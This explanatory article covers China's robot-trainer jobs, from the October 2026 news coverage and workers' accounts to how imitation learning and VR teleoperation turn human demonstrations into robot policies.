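# Robot trainers in China: how people teach robots by demonstration, and what the job is like

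## What a robot trainer does

A robot trainer is paid to produce examples from which a robot learns to do physical work. Some trainers steer a robot through a task while wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset and holding controllers. Others work without a robot, folding shirts or stocking shelves while a camera on their head films their hands. Both methods produce recordings, which companies use in large numbers to train the software that moves a robot. China's government added a related occupation to its official list in September 2026, and the job became an international news story a month later.

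### The reports of October 2026

*Lý do loạt công ty Trung Quốc thuê người về dạy robot* (2026), published on 14 October by the Vietnamese news site Dân trí, described robot training as a trend in China's labour market. The next day, Russia's Москва 24 published *Профессия тренера роботов стала набирать популярность в Китае* (2026), with a headline about the profession gaining popularity in China, and Vietnam's Báo Văn Hóa published *Huấn luyện viên robot gấp quần áo, rửa bát* (2026), which reported pay of up to US$900 a month.

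A fuller account appeared the same day on Sputnik Србија, the Serbian site of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *Колико зарађују тренери робота обучавајући их за кућне послове* (2026) relayed an article from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and gave a pay range of 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Dân trí's *Kiếm hơn 23 triệu đồng/tháng nhờ dạy robot rửa chén* (2026) gives the same range. The headlines in several languages may well come from one piece of reporting, so their number is weak evidence of a boom.

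According to Sputnik Србија, employers advertise the work on social media and job platforms. The adverts attract unemployed people, young people looking for temporary work, and people who need flexible hours. Liu Jun, 40, lost her job in the car industry and struggled to find another because of her age. She then worked in a Beijing studio, moving cups and scrubbing surfaces while sensors logged each movement. Sun, a 22-year-old student from Shanxi province, spent his summer holiday folding clothes and cleaning floors in a standardised way. Guo, in Jiangsu province, works from home for about six hours a day, stacking books and wiping tables. Some of the work is outdoors. In August the company Physen AI partnered with a municipal services firm to equip street cleaners with devices that record how they sweep and how they react to events such as an electric bike passing.

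Some Chinese social media users saw robot training as a new kind of flexible job, while others found it ironic that people were teaching machines that may later take over the same work.

The job existed before the headlines about it. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised an investigation by the magazine Rest of World, which found hundreds of young people in VR headsets and exoskeletons (wearable frames that track the limbs) folding clothes and opening microwave doors at a Shanghai start-up's facility. In June, *Uno de los trabajos del futuro en China* (Parolari, 2026) described operators in Shenzhen who wore headsets, body sensors and haptic gloves, which pass a sense of touch back to the hand.

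### Why robots need people to show them

Robot trainers work in embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. The machine may be a single robotic arm. Often it is a humanoid robot, shaped roughly like a human body, though some of the robots roll on wheels.

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, could start with text already on the internet. No comparable record of physical action existed. A web video of someone folding trousers shows roughly what happens, but it doesn't record how far each joint turned or how hard the fingers pressed, and it shows a human hand where the robot may have a claw. "We don't have a robot internet yet," the roboticist Christoforos Mavrogiannis said in AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026). Companies that want such a record have to create it by paying people to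 perform the movements.

China has many humanoid robots that still need training. *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that more than 140 Chinese manufacturers make humanoid robots and that they shipped 14,400 units in 2025, about 80 percent of the world total. These machines can run, jump and dance in controlled settings, but ordinary work is harder because the layout of a kitchen or a stockroom keeps changing. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* quoted one interviewee's estimate that fewer than 5 percent of the humanoid robots China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical tasks on a factory line, largely because good real-world data was lacking. The problem probably has other causes too.

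More recordings may not solve it, either. The trainers' jobs depend on the industry's bet that robots will improve with more data, as language models did. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, did not think the idea crazy, "just very unproven", according to *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026), a Rest of World article republished by Scroll.in.

### What a trainer records

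Trainers in Beijing practise tasks such as getting a medicine bottle out of a cabinet. A single performance of the task, from start to finish, is a demonstration. Each demonstration contains a trajectory, which is a long table of time-stamped positions, joint angles and gripper states. In one row, the elbow might be at a certain angle with the gripper open. In a row from a fraction of a second later, the elbow might be slightly straighter and the gripper starting to close. Cameras film the scene at the same time, so each row has a matching picture.

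Our China Story's *Robot Trainer*, an explainer on new professions, says trainers must repeat each set of actions thousands to tens of thousands of times, varying the angle and position. It adds that they should ideally complete the action in one go, with few corrections.

There are three main ways to make these recordings.

In teleoperation, a trainer directly controls a robot's movements from a distance to record them. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) reports on a visit to a centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district, where nearly 200 instructors with headsets and control levers work with 100 humanoid robots. The robots are 1.66 metres tall and mirror the instructors' motions.

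A handheld gripper is a copy of a robot's gripper with a camera attached, which the trainer operates by hand to do the task without the robot. The Standard reported that companies recruit for this work on social media, where they call the job "Universal Manipulation Interface data collectors".

For a first-person recording, the trainer wears a camera on the head or chest and does the task with their own hands. Xinhua's *Chinese robots learn their craft from human mentors* (2026) shows a cobbler in Hebei province wearing recording gear while mending shoes, and a data collector in Dongguan wearing a helmet camera and sensor gloves while stocking supermarket shelves.

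Much of the teleoperation happens at training grounds, sites with mock homes, shops or production lines where people operate robots and record them. The one in Shijingshan covers 10,000 square metres. According to Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025), it has 16 full-scale settings, ranging from industrial manufacturing to care for the elderly. At such sites, Xinhua reported, rows of robots pick up water bottles, slide trays into microwaves and scan parcel labels, while people in motion-capture suits nearby fold laundry and smooth bedsheets. Robots can work longer hours than people, and a company planning a training ground in Fujian province wants each of its robots to work 24 hours a day, as Fujian government (2026) reported. A robot under remote control needs a human operator for all of those hours.

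Chinese media often call these sites schools. Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) describes a robot school in Hangzhou with a first class of thirty robots, just four of which "graduated" into jobs after more than two months. One guides visitors around a museum, another gives tours of the school itself, a third inspects a Nestlé workshop in Tianjin, and the fourth plays the piano in South Korea. Only the inspection job looks much like the factory work that the industry is aiming for.

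### Data collectors and technicians

The term "robot trainer" covers two rather different jobs. Data collectors only record demonstrations, while technicians also use the recordings to get a robot working.

Nuannuan is a data collector featured in 虎嗅网's *我在深圳，给机器人当“老师”，月入八千* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about young people in Shenzhen who act as "teachers" to robots. She wears a helmet with a camera wired to a battery pack at her waist. For eight hours a day she repeats set actions, such as taking goods off a supermarket shelf and putting them in a basket, up to several hundred times each. She is not allowed to look anyone in the eye or answer if someone speaks to her, because a stray face or voice can spoil a recording that runs for tens of minutes. Other people handle the recordings afterwards. A colleague saw no real difference between this work and tightening screws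 on a production line, except that the pay was slightly better.

Tang Zixiang is a technician at Sevnce Robotics, a company in Chongqing that builds robots for the petroleum, chemical and power industries. Xinhua's *China's booming embodied AI industry creates new professions* (2026) described his routine. He sets knobs to different positions and angles to imitate different working conditions, and trains a model on the resulting data. He then loads the model onto a robotic arm, tests it and refines it. He said technicians also have to define how fast and accurate the robot must be, check whether it can recover from a failed attempt, and determine when it should stop or call for a person.

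Dealing with failures takes up a good part of a technician's day. *How is China's Gen Z redefining human value in AI's emerging workplace?* (Lin, 2026) describes a robot that performed flawlessly in the laboratory but fumbled in a real factory, where the light was dimmer and a part lay a few centimetres out of place. Jiang Zebin, whose job is to fix such failures, works through the day's data-collection tasks and the previous day's leftover data, retrains the model and puts it back on a physical robot. If the robot still gets the task wrong, he adjusts the training and starts again.

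So technicians collect data too, but collectors do none of the retraining or testing. The entry requirements differ accordingly. Tang has a postgraduate degree in computer science, while the adverts that drew Nuannuan asked for very little schooling. People like Xu Mengfan, 23, who operates humanoid robots at an innovation centre in Wuhan, fall between the two. Xinhua's *Chinese youth embrace new careers as AI boom reshapes job market* (2026) quoted her as saying that she and her colleagues began with "the most accessible trainer roles" and took about three months to become proficient. Her work is skilled, but a separate engineer at the centre handles robot maintenance.

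### What the job is called

The job has no settled name. In May, Xinhua's *AI reshaping how people work, create, collaborate* (2026) called Chen Xin, who guides a robot through packing popcorn at the Shanghai data centre of the robot maker AgiBot, a "data collector for humanoid robots", and explained the term as a kind of human teacher. A month later the same agency gave the official title of Xu's job in Wuhan as "humanoid robot trainer". Notebookcheck's *Be a robot 'coach' at China's largest humanoid training facility* uses "robot coach". Workers also use other names. A part-timer in Shanghai said the staff there call themselves "cyber-laborers", and Jiang prefers "robotics engineer".

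The government's list uses another title. On 9 September 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security released 11 new professions, including one that ChinaTechNews' *China Just Created Official 'Robot Whisperer' Jobs* (2026) translates as "embodied intelligence robot application technician". Other English versions use "embodied AI" or add a hyphen, but they all translate the same Chinese title. Two related jobs on the list are easy to confuse with it: the motion data analyst and the digital twin engineer, who builds virtual copies of factories or homes in which a robot can practise.

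The recognised occupation is that of a technician, and it is broader and more technical than demonstrating chores to robots. Of the people in the October stories, Tang and Jiang fit that title, while Liu with her cups and Guo with her books are data collectors. A headline that puts Liu and Guo next to the news of official recognition can leave the impression that the state has certified demonstrating chores as a profession.

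### What "popular" can mean

"Gaining popularity" has at least three readings, and each needs its own evidence.

The number of robot trainer jobs may be growing, but showing that would require a count of trainers, or at least of vacancies, at two different dates. The October coverage instead cites recruitment posts, which Dân trí described as numerous on Chinese social media. These are a poor measure of the number of jobs, since one post can advertise many jobs and several agencies can advertise the same one. Employers may also be replacing staff rather than adding jobs. Sputnik Србија reported that many trainers quit fairly soon because the work is monotonous. ChinaTechNews cited a supply-demand ratio of up to 1:10 in embodied AI, but that figure refers to research and development jobs, not trainers.

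Or it may mean that more people want the job. The number of applications per vacancy would help show this, along with what other jobs the applicants could have got. Nuannuan took her job after an anxious month at home with no replies to her applications, and 虎嗅网 describes the work as a stopgap for most trainers. A large number of applicants like her would reflect the job market for graduates as much as robot training itself.

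The job could also be popular in the sense that people like the work once they have it. Surveys or figures on how long trainers stay would show whether this is true, but press reports instead quote individual trainers, who disagree. The part-timer in Shanghai told Rest of World that it was "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring". Sun thought the pay was too low for the physical and mental load. Guo likes that the paid work fits around her family. Dân trí's *Góc khuất nghề huấn luyện robot* (2026) describes exhaustion from washing dishes hundreds of times a day. A job can be popular in one of these senses and unpopular in another, because when other work is scarce, people will apply for jobs they plan to leave within months.

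## How recorded movements teach a robot

Developers use the recordings to train a policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. They adjust the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated actions, instead of writing rules for gripping a cup or closing a drawer. This method is called imitation learning. Its weaknesses explain much of what trainers have to do, including why it can be worth keeping a dropped bottle in a recording.

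### What one time step holds

Each row of a trajectory, together with its camera pictures, is one time step and teaches the robot what the trainer did in a particular situation. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) recorded the situation 50 times a second, as pictures from four cameras and 14 joint and gripper values for a pair of robot arms. Newer datasets add a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", so that one policy can learn many tasks.

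The recording also includes the action, which is the position the trainer told the robot to move to next. This can differ from where the robot actually went. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, a person moved two small "leader" arms by hand and two larger "follower" arms copied them. The team used the leaders' positions as the actions because the gap between leader and follower positions gives information about force. When the follower's gripper closes on a cup, its fingers stop, but the operator can keep squeezing the leader. A policy that learned only from the positions of the follower's fingers might touch the cup without gripping it.

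A five-minute task recorded at 25 frames a second gives 5 × 60 × 25 = 7,500 frames, and every frame is a training example. Fifty such demonstrations give 375,000 examples. But neighbouring frames look almost the same because they are only a twenty-fifth of a second apart, and if every recording shows the same cup on the same shelf, the robot gets no examples of other cups or shelves.

### Fitting the policy

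To fit a policy, developers need a measure of how far its predictions are from the recorded actions. They call this measure the loss, and a common version is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i,\ell_i)-a_i\right\rVert_1$$

Here $N$ is the total number of time steps in all the demonstrations, and $i$ labels one of those steps. The observation $o_i$ contains the pictures, joint angles and gripper state at that step, $\ell_i$ is the instruction, and $a_i$ is the recorded action. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. The double bars with the small 1 mean taking the difference for each joint, dropping any minus sign and adding up the results. If the trainer moved the elbow to 40 degrees and the wrist to 92, and the policy predicted 41 and 90, the loss for that step is 1 + 2 = 3. $L(\theta)$ is the average loss over all the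 steps.

Training starts with a policy that predicts badly. A computer takes a batch of time steps, works out which small change to $\theta$ would lower the loss on them, makes that change and moves on to the next batch. Zhao and colleagues' policy had about 80 million adjustable numbers and took around five hours to train on one graphics card.

The formula measures only how closely the policy's movements match the trainer's, so the loss can fall even if the cup never ends up on the shelf. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no reliable link yet between a lower loss and success at the task.

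Averaging different demonstrations can also cause problems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, give the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block. Some demonstrations go round the block on the left and others on the right. A policy that always produces the same movement in the same situation can end up between the two paths and run into the block. Many newer policies instead start from random numbers and refine them in several passes into one complete movement, so they can go left on one attempt and right on the next. Developers call this diffusion or, in a related form, flow matching.

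### Why small errors grow

A policy can match the recordings almost perfectly and still fail on the robot, because the recordings contain only situations that competent people got into. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and the cup tilts. The next camera picture shows a tilted cup, which appears in none of the demonstrations, so the policy's next prediction is probably worse. The arm drifts further, and the following picture is even less like the demonstrations.

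Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how many mistakes this can cause, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result. If a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it stays in situations the trainer demonstrated, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps. The $T$ is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case the policy gets every later step wrong too, which is up to $T$ more mistakes.

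A ten-second task at 50 steps a second has 500 steps, so $T$ is 500. If a policy errs once in 10,000 steps and its mistakes don't affect later steps, the robot makes an average of 0.05 mistakes per attempt, or one in every 20 attempts. The bound is 25 per attempt. For the five-minute task of 7,500 steps, the average is 0.75 and the bound is 5,625, which is 225 times as high for 15 times as many steps. Real robots usually do better than the bound because many slips are harmless, but Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems errors do grow with the square of the task's length.

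Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The half-trained policy takes control, and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. These examples are added to the dataset, the policy trains again on all the data, and the cycle repeats. The bound on the extra cost then falls to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length. When a mistake can't be undone, as with a smashed glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a proof that, in the worst case, asking the expert does not improve on plain imitation.

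Most household slips are easier to fix than a smashed glass, so the idea is still useful. But it is awkward to carry out with a robot arm, because the expert has to supply joint positions for a movement that someone else's program started. Trainers can more simply record recoveries. If a bottle slips, the trainer picks it up again, and the whole episode stays in the dataset.

AgiBot and its university partners kept recoveries from failures in AgiBot World, a large collection of teleoperated demonstrations. According to the AgiBot-World team's *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), annotators labelled each recovery with the reason for the failure and when it happened. These episodes make up about 1 percent of the data. The team calls them invaluable but reports no test of how much they help. AgiBot also kept and labelled recoveries in its 2026 dataset.

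Our China Story's explainer, however, says trainers should ideally complete an action in one go. This advice makes sense because a policy that copies everything will copy the fumble along with the recovery. Labels can prevent this. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that learns from failed and clumsy episodes as well as good ones. People mark the segments that contain a mistake and score each episode from 1 to 5 for quality, and the model receives these labels during training. When operators later use the robot, they ask the model for a high-quality performance without mistakes.

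### Predicting several actions at once

Zhao and colleagues addressed compounding errors differently, by giving the policy fewer chances to make a mistake. Their policy predicts the next $k$ positions together, as a chunk. In the simplest version, the robot carries out the whole chunk before the policy receives new camera images. With $k$ = 100, a 500-step task needs only five predictions.

The team tested the idea on two simulated tasks: passing a cube from one arm to the other and pushing a peg into a socket in mid-air. Each task had one set of demonstrations from humans and one from a scripted program. Averaged over these four cases, the success rate rose from 1 percent with single steps to 44 percent with chunks of 100 steps. It dropped slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, which the team thought was partly because the robot was slow to react.

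Chunks also help with hesitation. If a trainer stops to think for half a second, the recording contains a series of nearly identical pictures, each paired with the action of staying still. A policy that predicts one step at a time can learn to stay still whenever it sees a similar picture, and freeze. A policy that predicts a chunk is less likely to get stuck, because the chunk can include both the pause and the movement that follows it.

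For most tasks, the real arms learned from 50 demonstrations, or around ten minutes of recording per task. They pushed a battery into a remote control in 96 percent of attempts. They threaded a velcro cable tie in only 20 percent, even with 100 demonstrations, partly because the black tie was hard to see against the dark background in the camera images. More recordings from the same cameras might not have helped much.

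Chunks are now standard. AgiBot's GO-1 model predicts about 30 actions at a time, which is roughly a second of movement at the rate the company records. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues write the goal of training as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-h:t},\,C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of recorded actions from time $t$ to $H$ steps later, and $o_{t-h:t}$ is what the robot sensed over the last $h$ steps. $C_t$ is the context, which includes the instruction and the quality labels. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the trainers' actual movements as probable as possible. The robot is still learning to imitate the trainers, as before, but the match is now measured by probability instead of distance.

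### Mixed data first, then the task

Zhao and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch for each task, so the policy that could insert a battery had no training in putting on a shoe. Developers now usually train one large model on many tasks (pretraining), then continue training it on demonstrations of the task they care about (fine-tuning).

The model is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and an instruction and puts out robot movements. It starts as a vision-language model that has learned to connect pictures with words, so it may recognise a kettle before any trainer has demonstrated how to use one. One such model, π0.7, has about five billion adjustable numbers. Four billion come from Google's Gemma 3, and 860 million belong to the part that generates the movements.

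Pretraining uses all the kinds of recording that trainers make. *Magic-W0* (2026) combined first-person recordings of people, demonstrations with handheld grippers, teleoperated robots, simulations, and ordinary picture-and-text data. These sources describe movement differently because a human hand and a two-fingered gripper have different joints, so *Magic-W0* converted the movements to a common list of 34 numbers, each with a fixed meaning.

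AgiBot World shows how much teleoperation can go into this stage. It contains 1,001,552 trajectories from 100 robots in a 4,000-square-metre facility, covering 217 tasks and 106 scenes. The recordings last 2,976.4 hours, or more than 320 million time steps at 30 steps a second. Karl Pertsch, a robotics researcher whom Davison interviewed for *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, recalled that the largest research datasets around 2023 had only a few tens of hours. He said 21 institutions then pooled about 2,000 hours in a collection called Open X-Embodiment.

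The AgiBot-World team compared the two collections by pretraining the same model on each. A fully completed task scored 1, and partial success earned partial credit. The model pretrained on AgiBot World scored 0.77 in familiar settings and 0.67 in unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.47 and 0.38 for Open X-Embodiment. Because of the partial credit, the 0.30 gap in familiar settings does not mean that 30 percent more attempts succeeded. The test tasks also came from AgiBot World, which gave the team's own data an advantage.

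Fine-tuning needs far fewer recordings, typically tens to hundreds of demonstrations. The AgiBot-World team used about 500 for wiping a table. Some tests isolate this stage. In one track of *RoboColosseum* (2026), a benchmark that runs on real robots, competitors may fine-tune their models only on the demonstrations supplied for the task.

A pretrained model can learn what a task is from one demonstration, but usually needs more than that to do it well. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a model just one demonstration. The robot then made recognisable attempts at the task, but in some cases it succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and it needed hours of practice on its own to become reliable.

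With the newest models, developers can sometimes skip fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can fold laundry and operate an espresso machine straight after its general training. It also folded T-shirts on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data, with a success rate of 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model had learned to fold from recordings on other robots. The company has also had a person talk the robot through kitchen-appliance tasks that nobody had demonstrated.

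### More repetitions or more rooms

A trainer who has recorded a movement with one bottle fifty times can record it again, switch to another bottle or move to another kitchen. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice using more than 40,000 demonstrations collected with handheld grippers and over 15,000 tests on real robots.

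The researchers concentrated on two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. One set of recordings used 32 objects in the same room, another used the same object in 32 rooms, and a third changed the object and room together. Trainers recorded 120 demonstrations for each object, room or pair. The researchers then trained many policies on different portions of this data, using from one to 32 objects or rooms and from a thirty-second of the demonstrations to all of them. They tested every policy on objects or rooms that were not in its training data. Testers scored each step of the task and ran the policies in random order to reduce bias.

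Greater variety clearly gave better results. With eight training objects, scores on new objects passed 0.8 out of 1, and with 32 they passed 0.9. New rooms were harder than new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law, $Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$, where $Y$ is 1 minus the score, $X$ is the number of objects or rooms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. Since $\alpha$ is negative, each doubling of $X$ cuts the remaining shortfall by about the same fraction.

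Repeating a task with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per room-and-object pair, whether the robot was trained on 8, 16 or 32 pairs. The team advised visiting as many rooms as possible, using a different object in each one and recording about 50 demonstrations there. They tried this on two new tasks, with four people collecting the data in one afternoon. In new rooms with new objects, the robots succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts to fold towels and 90 percent of attempts to unplug a charger.

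The tasks were short, each had its own policy, and each power law is based on only six data points. The researchers expected harder manual work to need more than 50 demonstrations. Their policies also lacked the large-scale pretraining on robot data that is common now, so it was unclear whether the result would apply to pretrained policies.

Shi and colleagues, some of whom worked at AgiBot, compared three pretraining sets drawn from AgiBot World, each a tenth of the full dataset. The first had few scenes. The second had few tasks, which the researchers picked for their similarity to the final tests. The third kept the full mixture of scenes and tasks. After fine-tuning on identical data, the models scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46, respectively. The model trained on the full mixture scored highest even though that set contained fewer examples of the skills the tests required. When the researchers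 added distractions or changed the objects and surroundings, a lack of scenes lowered performance more than a lack of skills.

More demonstrations still helped, as long as they stayed varied. The average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The last increase quadrupled the number of demonstrations and added 0.05 to the score.

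Other experiments had mostly similar results. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a test in which Physical Intelligence raised the number of locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data fixed. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved, and the model trained in 104 locations performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), researchers trained 76 policies on between one and 16 objects and found that using more objects reduced the number of demonstrations needed per object, though each extra object helped less than the one before. *EgoVerse* (2026), which used first-person recordings of people, likewise found that variety of scenes was the most reliable source of improvement.

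By contrast, *MolmoB0T* (2026), a large simulation study, found that performance at picking up objects improved as demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000, but extra environments made little difference when the number of demonstrations stayed at 50,000. The researchers suspect that the shapes of objects matter more for this task than the look of the room. Each environment also had several rooms, so even the smaller sets of environments may have had enough variety.

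Precise work is a clearer exception. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm insert a peg into a hole, with clearances from 10 millimetres down to 4. They trained the policies to do one job accurately in a fixed type of setting, as a factory would, so new rooms were not the difficulty. For a given success rate, the number of demonstrations $N$ followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

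where $P$ is the clearance, $c$ is the tightest clearance the system can approach, and $m$ and $n$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the fraction shoots up and takes the number of demonstrations with it. Tightening the clearance from 7 to 4 millimetres added more than four times as much to $\log N$ as tightening it from 10 to 7. A camera on the robot's wrist lowered $c$, and so did better demonstrations. For a job like this, the money for another thousand recordings might be better spent on a camera.

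Shi and colleagues found that some variety in the recordings is harmful, because differences in speed between operators make the policy worse. Two trainers may move a slice of bread along exactly the same path, but one second after they start, one has finished and the other is halfway there. The same picture then has two different correct answers. The researchers trained a second model to estimate the usual speed for each situation and adjusted the recordings to fit it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using two and a half times the pretraining data would have. The problem with speed differences may be one reason why employers ask trainers like Sun, the student from Shanxi, to fold clothes in a standardised way.

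### Choosing the next recording

Once a trainer has 50 good recordings of one bottle on one table, another will probably teach the robot very little. A different bottle is more useful, and a different bottle in a different room is more useful still. Trainers can vary the objects and rooms most easily with a handheld gripper, which fits in a bag. At a training ground, somebody has to rebuild or at least rearrange the kitchen, so it is tempting to keep recording in the existing rooms.

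Our China Story reports thousands to tens of thousands of repetitions, which looks excessive compared with Lin and colleagues' 50. AgiBot World averages about 4,600 trajectories per task. Such numbers make sense if the objects, positions and surroundings keep changing, or if the task is long or needs millimetre accuracy. If the repetitions barely vary, much of the effort is probably wasted.

The most reliable way to decide what to record next is to look at where the robot fails. The AgiBot-World team first collected a small set of demonstrations, trained a policy on it and watched the robot. When the robot paused for a long time before moving, the team traced the problem to idle moments at the start of the recordings. They changed the instructions for trainers and cut the idle frames. Similarly, if a robot fails only in dim light, the next recordings should come from a darker room. *Teach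 and Grow* (2026) describes a more systematic method, factored scaling curves, which researchers use to estimate which feature of the surroundings most needs extra data before anyone records it.

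## Operating a robot with a headset and controllers

People at a training ground usually make recordings by steering a robot through the same task again and again. *三工视频·新360行之人形机器人训练师丨我是机器人的“班主任”* (柳, 2026), a video feature for the newspaper Workers' Daily, profiles Tan Ning, who does this work in Qingdao. She has a degree in education and had expected to teach small children. At work, she puts on a VR headset, picks up two controllers and moves a robot's gripper towards a water bottle on a table. Sometimes the gripper closes on nothing or knocks the bottle over, and she has to reset the scene and start again. She repeats this grasp 1,000 times, and a counter on the computer goes up by one each time.

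### A session from start to finish

A session starts with the task instructions. *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, includes an interview with Zhengzheng, 26, who operates robots for a company in Beijing. She mostly folds towels and boxes, and finds it harder to stuff a soft pillow into its case. The company sets the steps and the starting position, with both hands held level in front of the body. If a step works badly on the robot, she suggests another way to do it.

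Next, the objects go on the table or shelf within view of the robot's cameras, ideally not in exactly the same place each time. Sputnik's *Inside Beijing's Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026) reported that each robot at the Shijingshan centre in Beijing has its own trainer. One 22-year-old trainer there was moving fruit from a table into a box. Three cameras on the robot's head and hands filmed the work while sensors in its body measured joint angles and forces.

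The trainer then calibrates the equipment so that the software can match the trainer's body to the robot's. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid whose operator stands upright for a moment during calibration. The software records the headset's position, uses it to estimate the position of the operator's hips, and records the height of the robot's head. In *TWIST2* (Ze, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the operator controls a walking humanoid with a headset, two hand controllers and two trackers strapped to the operator's lower legs. Set-up takes about a minute.

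The trainer presses a button on a controller to start recording. Some earlier systems for humanoids needed a second person to start and stop the session, but Ze and colleagues let the trainer do both with the hand controllers. If the trainer pauses and lowers their arms, the software moves the robot gradually to the new position when the session resumes. Another system, *VR-DAgger* (2026), shows a green or red overlay in the headset and pauses the recording if the trainer's hand and the robot's hand drift more than 15 centimetres apart.

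The trainer now performs the task. Seeed's *Data Collection*, a guide from a company that sells robotics kits, advises that every recording show the starting scene, the whole operation and the finished scene. For example, a recording of putting a bottle on a shelf should continue until the bottle is standing there and the gripper has let go.

Afterwards the trainer returns the bottle and the robot's arms to their starting positions and begins the next attempt. An expert using Ze and colleagues' system recorded 98 successful two-handed pick-and-place demonstrations in 18.5 minutes, or one every 11 seconds. When the robot also had to move around, each demonstration took 25 seconds. The pace is slower over a full working day. Zhengzheng, who works for 45 minutes and then rests for 15, can finish 200 recordings of a simple task in an afternoon, but difficult tasks can take a week. For her, the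 most frustrating part of the job is when a loose cable or a poor network connection makes a recording fail.

### From the trainer's hand to the robot's gripper

The robot can't copy the trainer's arm movements exactly, because its arms differ from the trainer's in length and joints. Software has to track the trainer's hand, then calculate where the robot's gripper should go and how to bend the joints to get it there.

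*XRoboToolkit* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the headset maker PICO that reports each controller's position as three numbers and its orientation as four, 90 times a second. The headset can also track 26 points on each bare hand, but only 60 times a second.

In their system, the gripper follows the controller only while the trainer holds down a grip button. In its simplest form, the rule for the gripper's position is

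$$p_{\text{gripper}}(t)=p_{\text{gripper}}(0)+\left[p_{\text{controller}}(t)-p_{\text{controller}}(0)\right]$$

where time 0 is the moment the trainer pressed the button. If the controller moves 10 centimetres to the right, so does the gripper. When the trainer's arm is stretched out uncomfortably far, they can let go of the button, bring the arm back and press again, much as people lift a computer mouse when it reaches the edge of the desk.

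For a humanoid, it is often more natural to measure from the body. Tao and colleagues use the hips:

$$T_{\text{gripper}}=\Delta_z\,T_{\text{robot hip}}\,\left(T_{\text{trainer hip}}\right)^{-1}\,T_{\text{controller}}$$

Each $T$ is a position and orientation. The two terms on the right give the controller's position relative to the trainer's hips, and $T_{\text{robot hip}}$ puts the gripper in the same position relative to the robot's hips. If the controller is 40 centimetres in front of the trainer's hips, the gripper goes 40 centimetres in front of the robot's. $\Delta_z$ shifts everything up or down, so the trainer can reach a low shelf with the robot without crouching.

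Copying distances works less well if the robot's arms are much shorter than the trainer's. *TeleOpBench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rescales each part of the body separately. If a person's forearm is 25 centimetres long and the robot's is 20, the software multiplies the forearm's length by 0.8. For the upper body, Ze and colleagues instead copy the direction each segment points, which doesn't depend on its length. They also match the positions of the feet, which otherwise tend to slide.

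Hands are harder to match. The robot in Ze and colleagues' tests had three fingers on each hand, so the team gave up on tracking the trainer's fingers and used a button on the controller:

$$q_{\text{hand}}=(1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{open}}+\alpha\,q_{\text{close}}$$

Here $q_{\text{open}}$ and $q_{\text{close}}$ are the finger joint angles for an open and a closed hand, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, every finger joint is halfway between open and closed. Other companies do translate finger movements. At IO-AI Tech in Shenzhen, Parolari reported, a visiting journalist wore a tracking glove and moved ten robot hands from different manufacturers at once. The company's software also has to allow for each robot's weight and centre of gravity, because a humanoid that copied its operator exactly could fall over.

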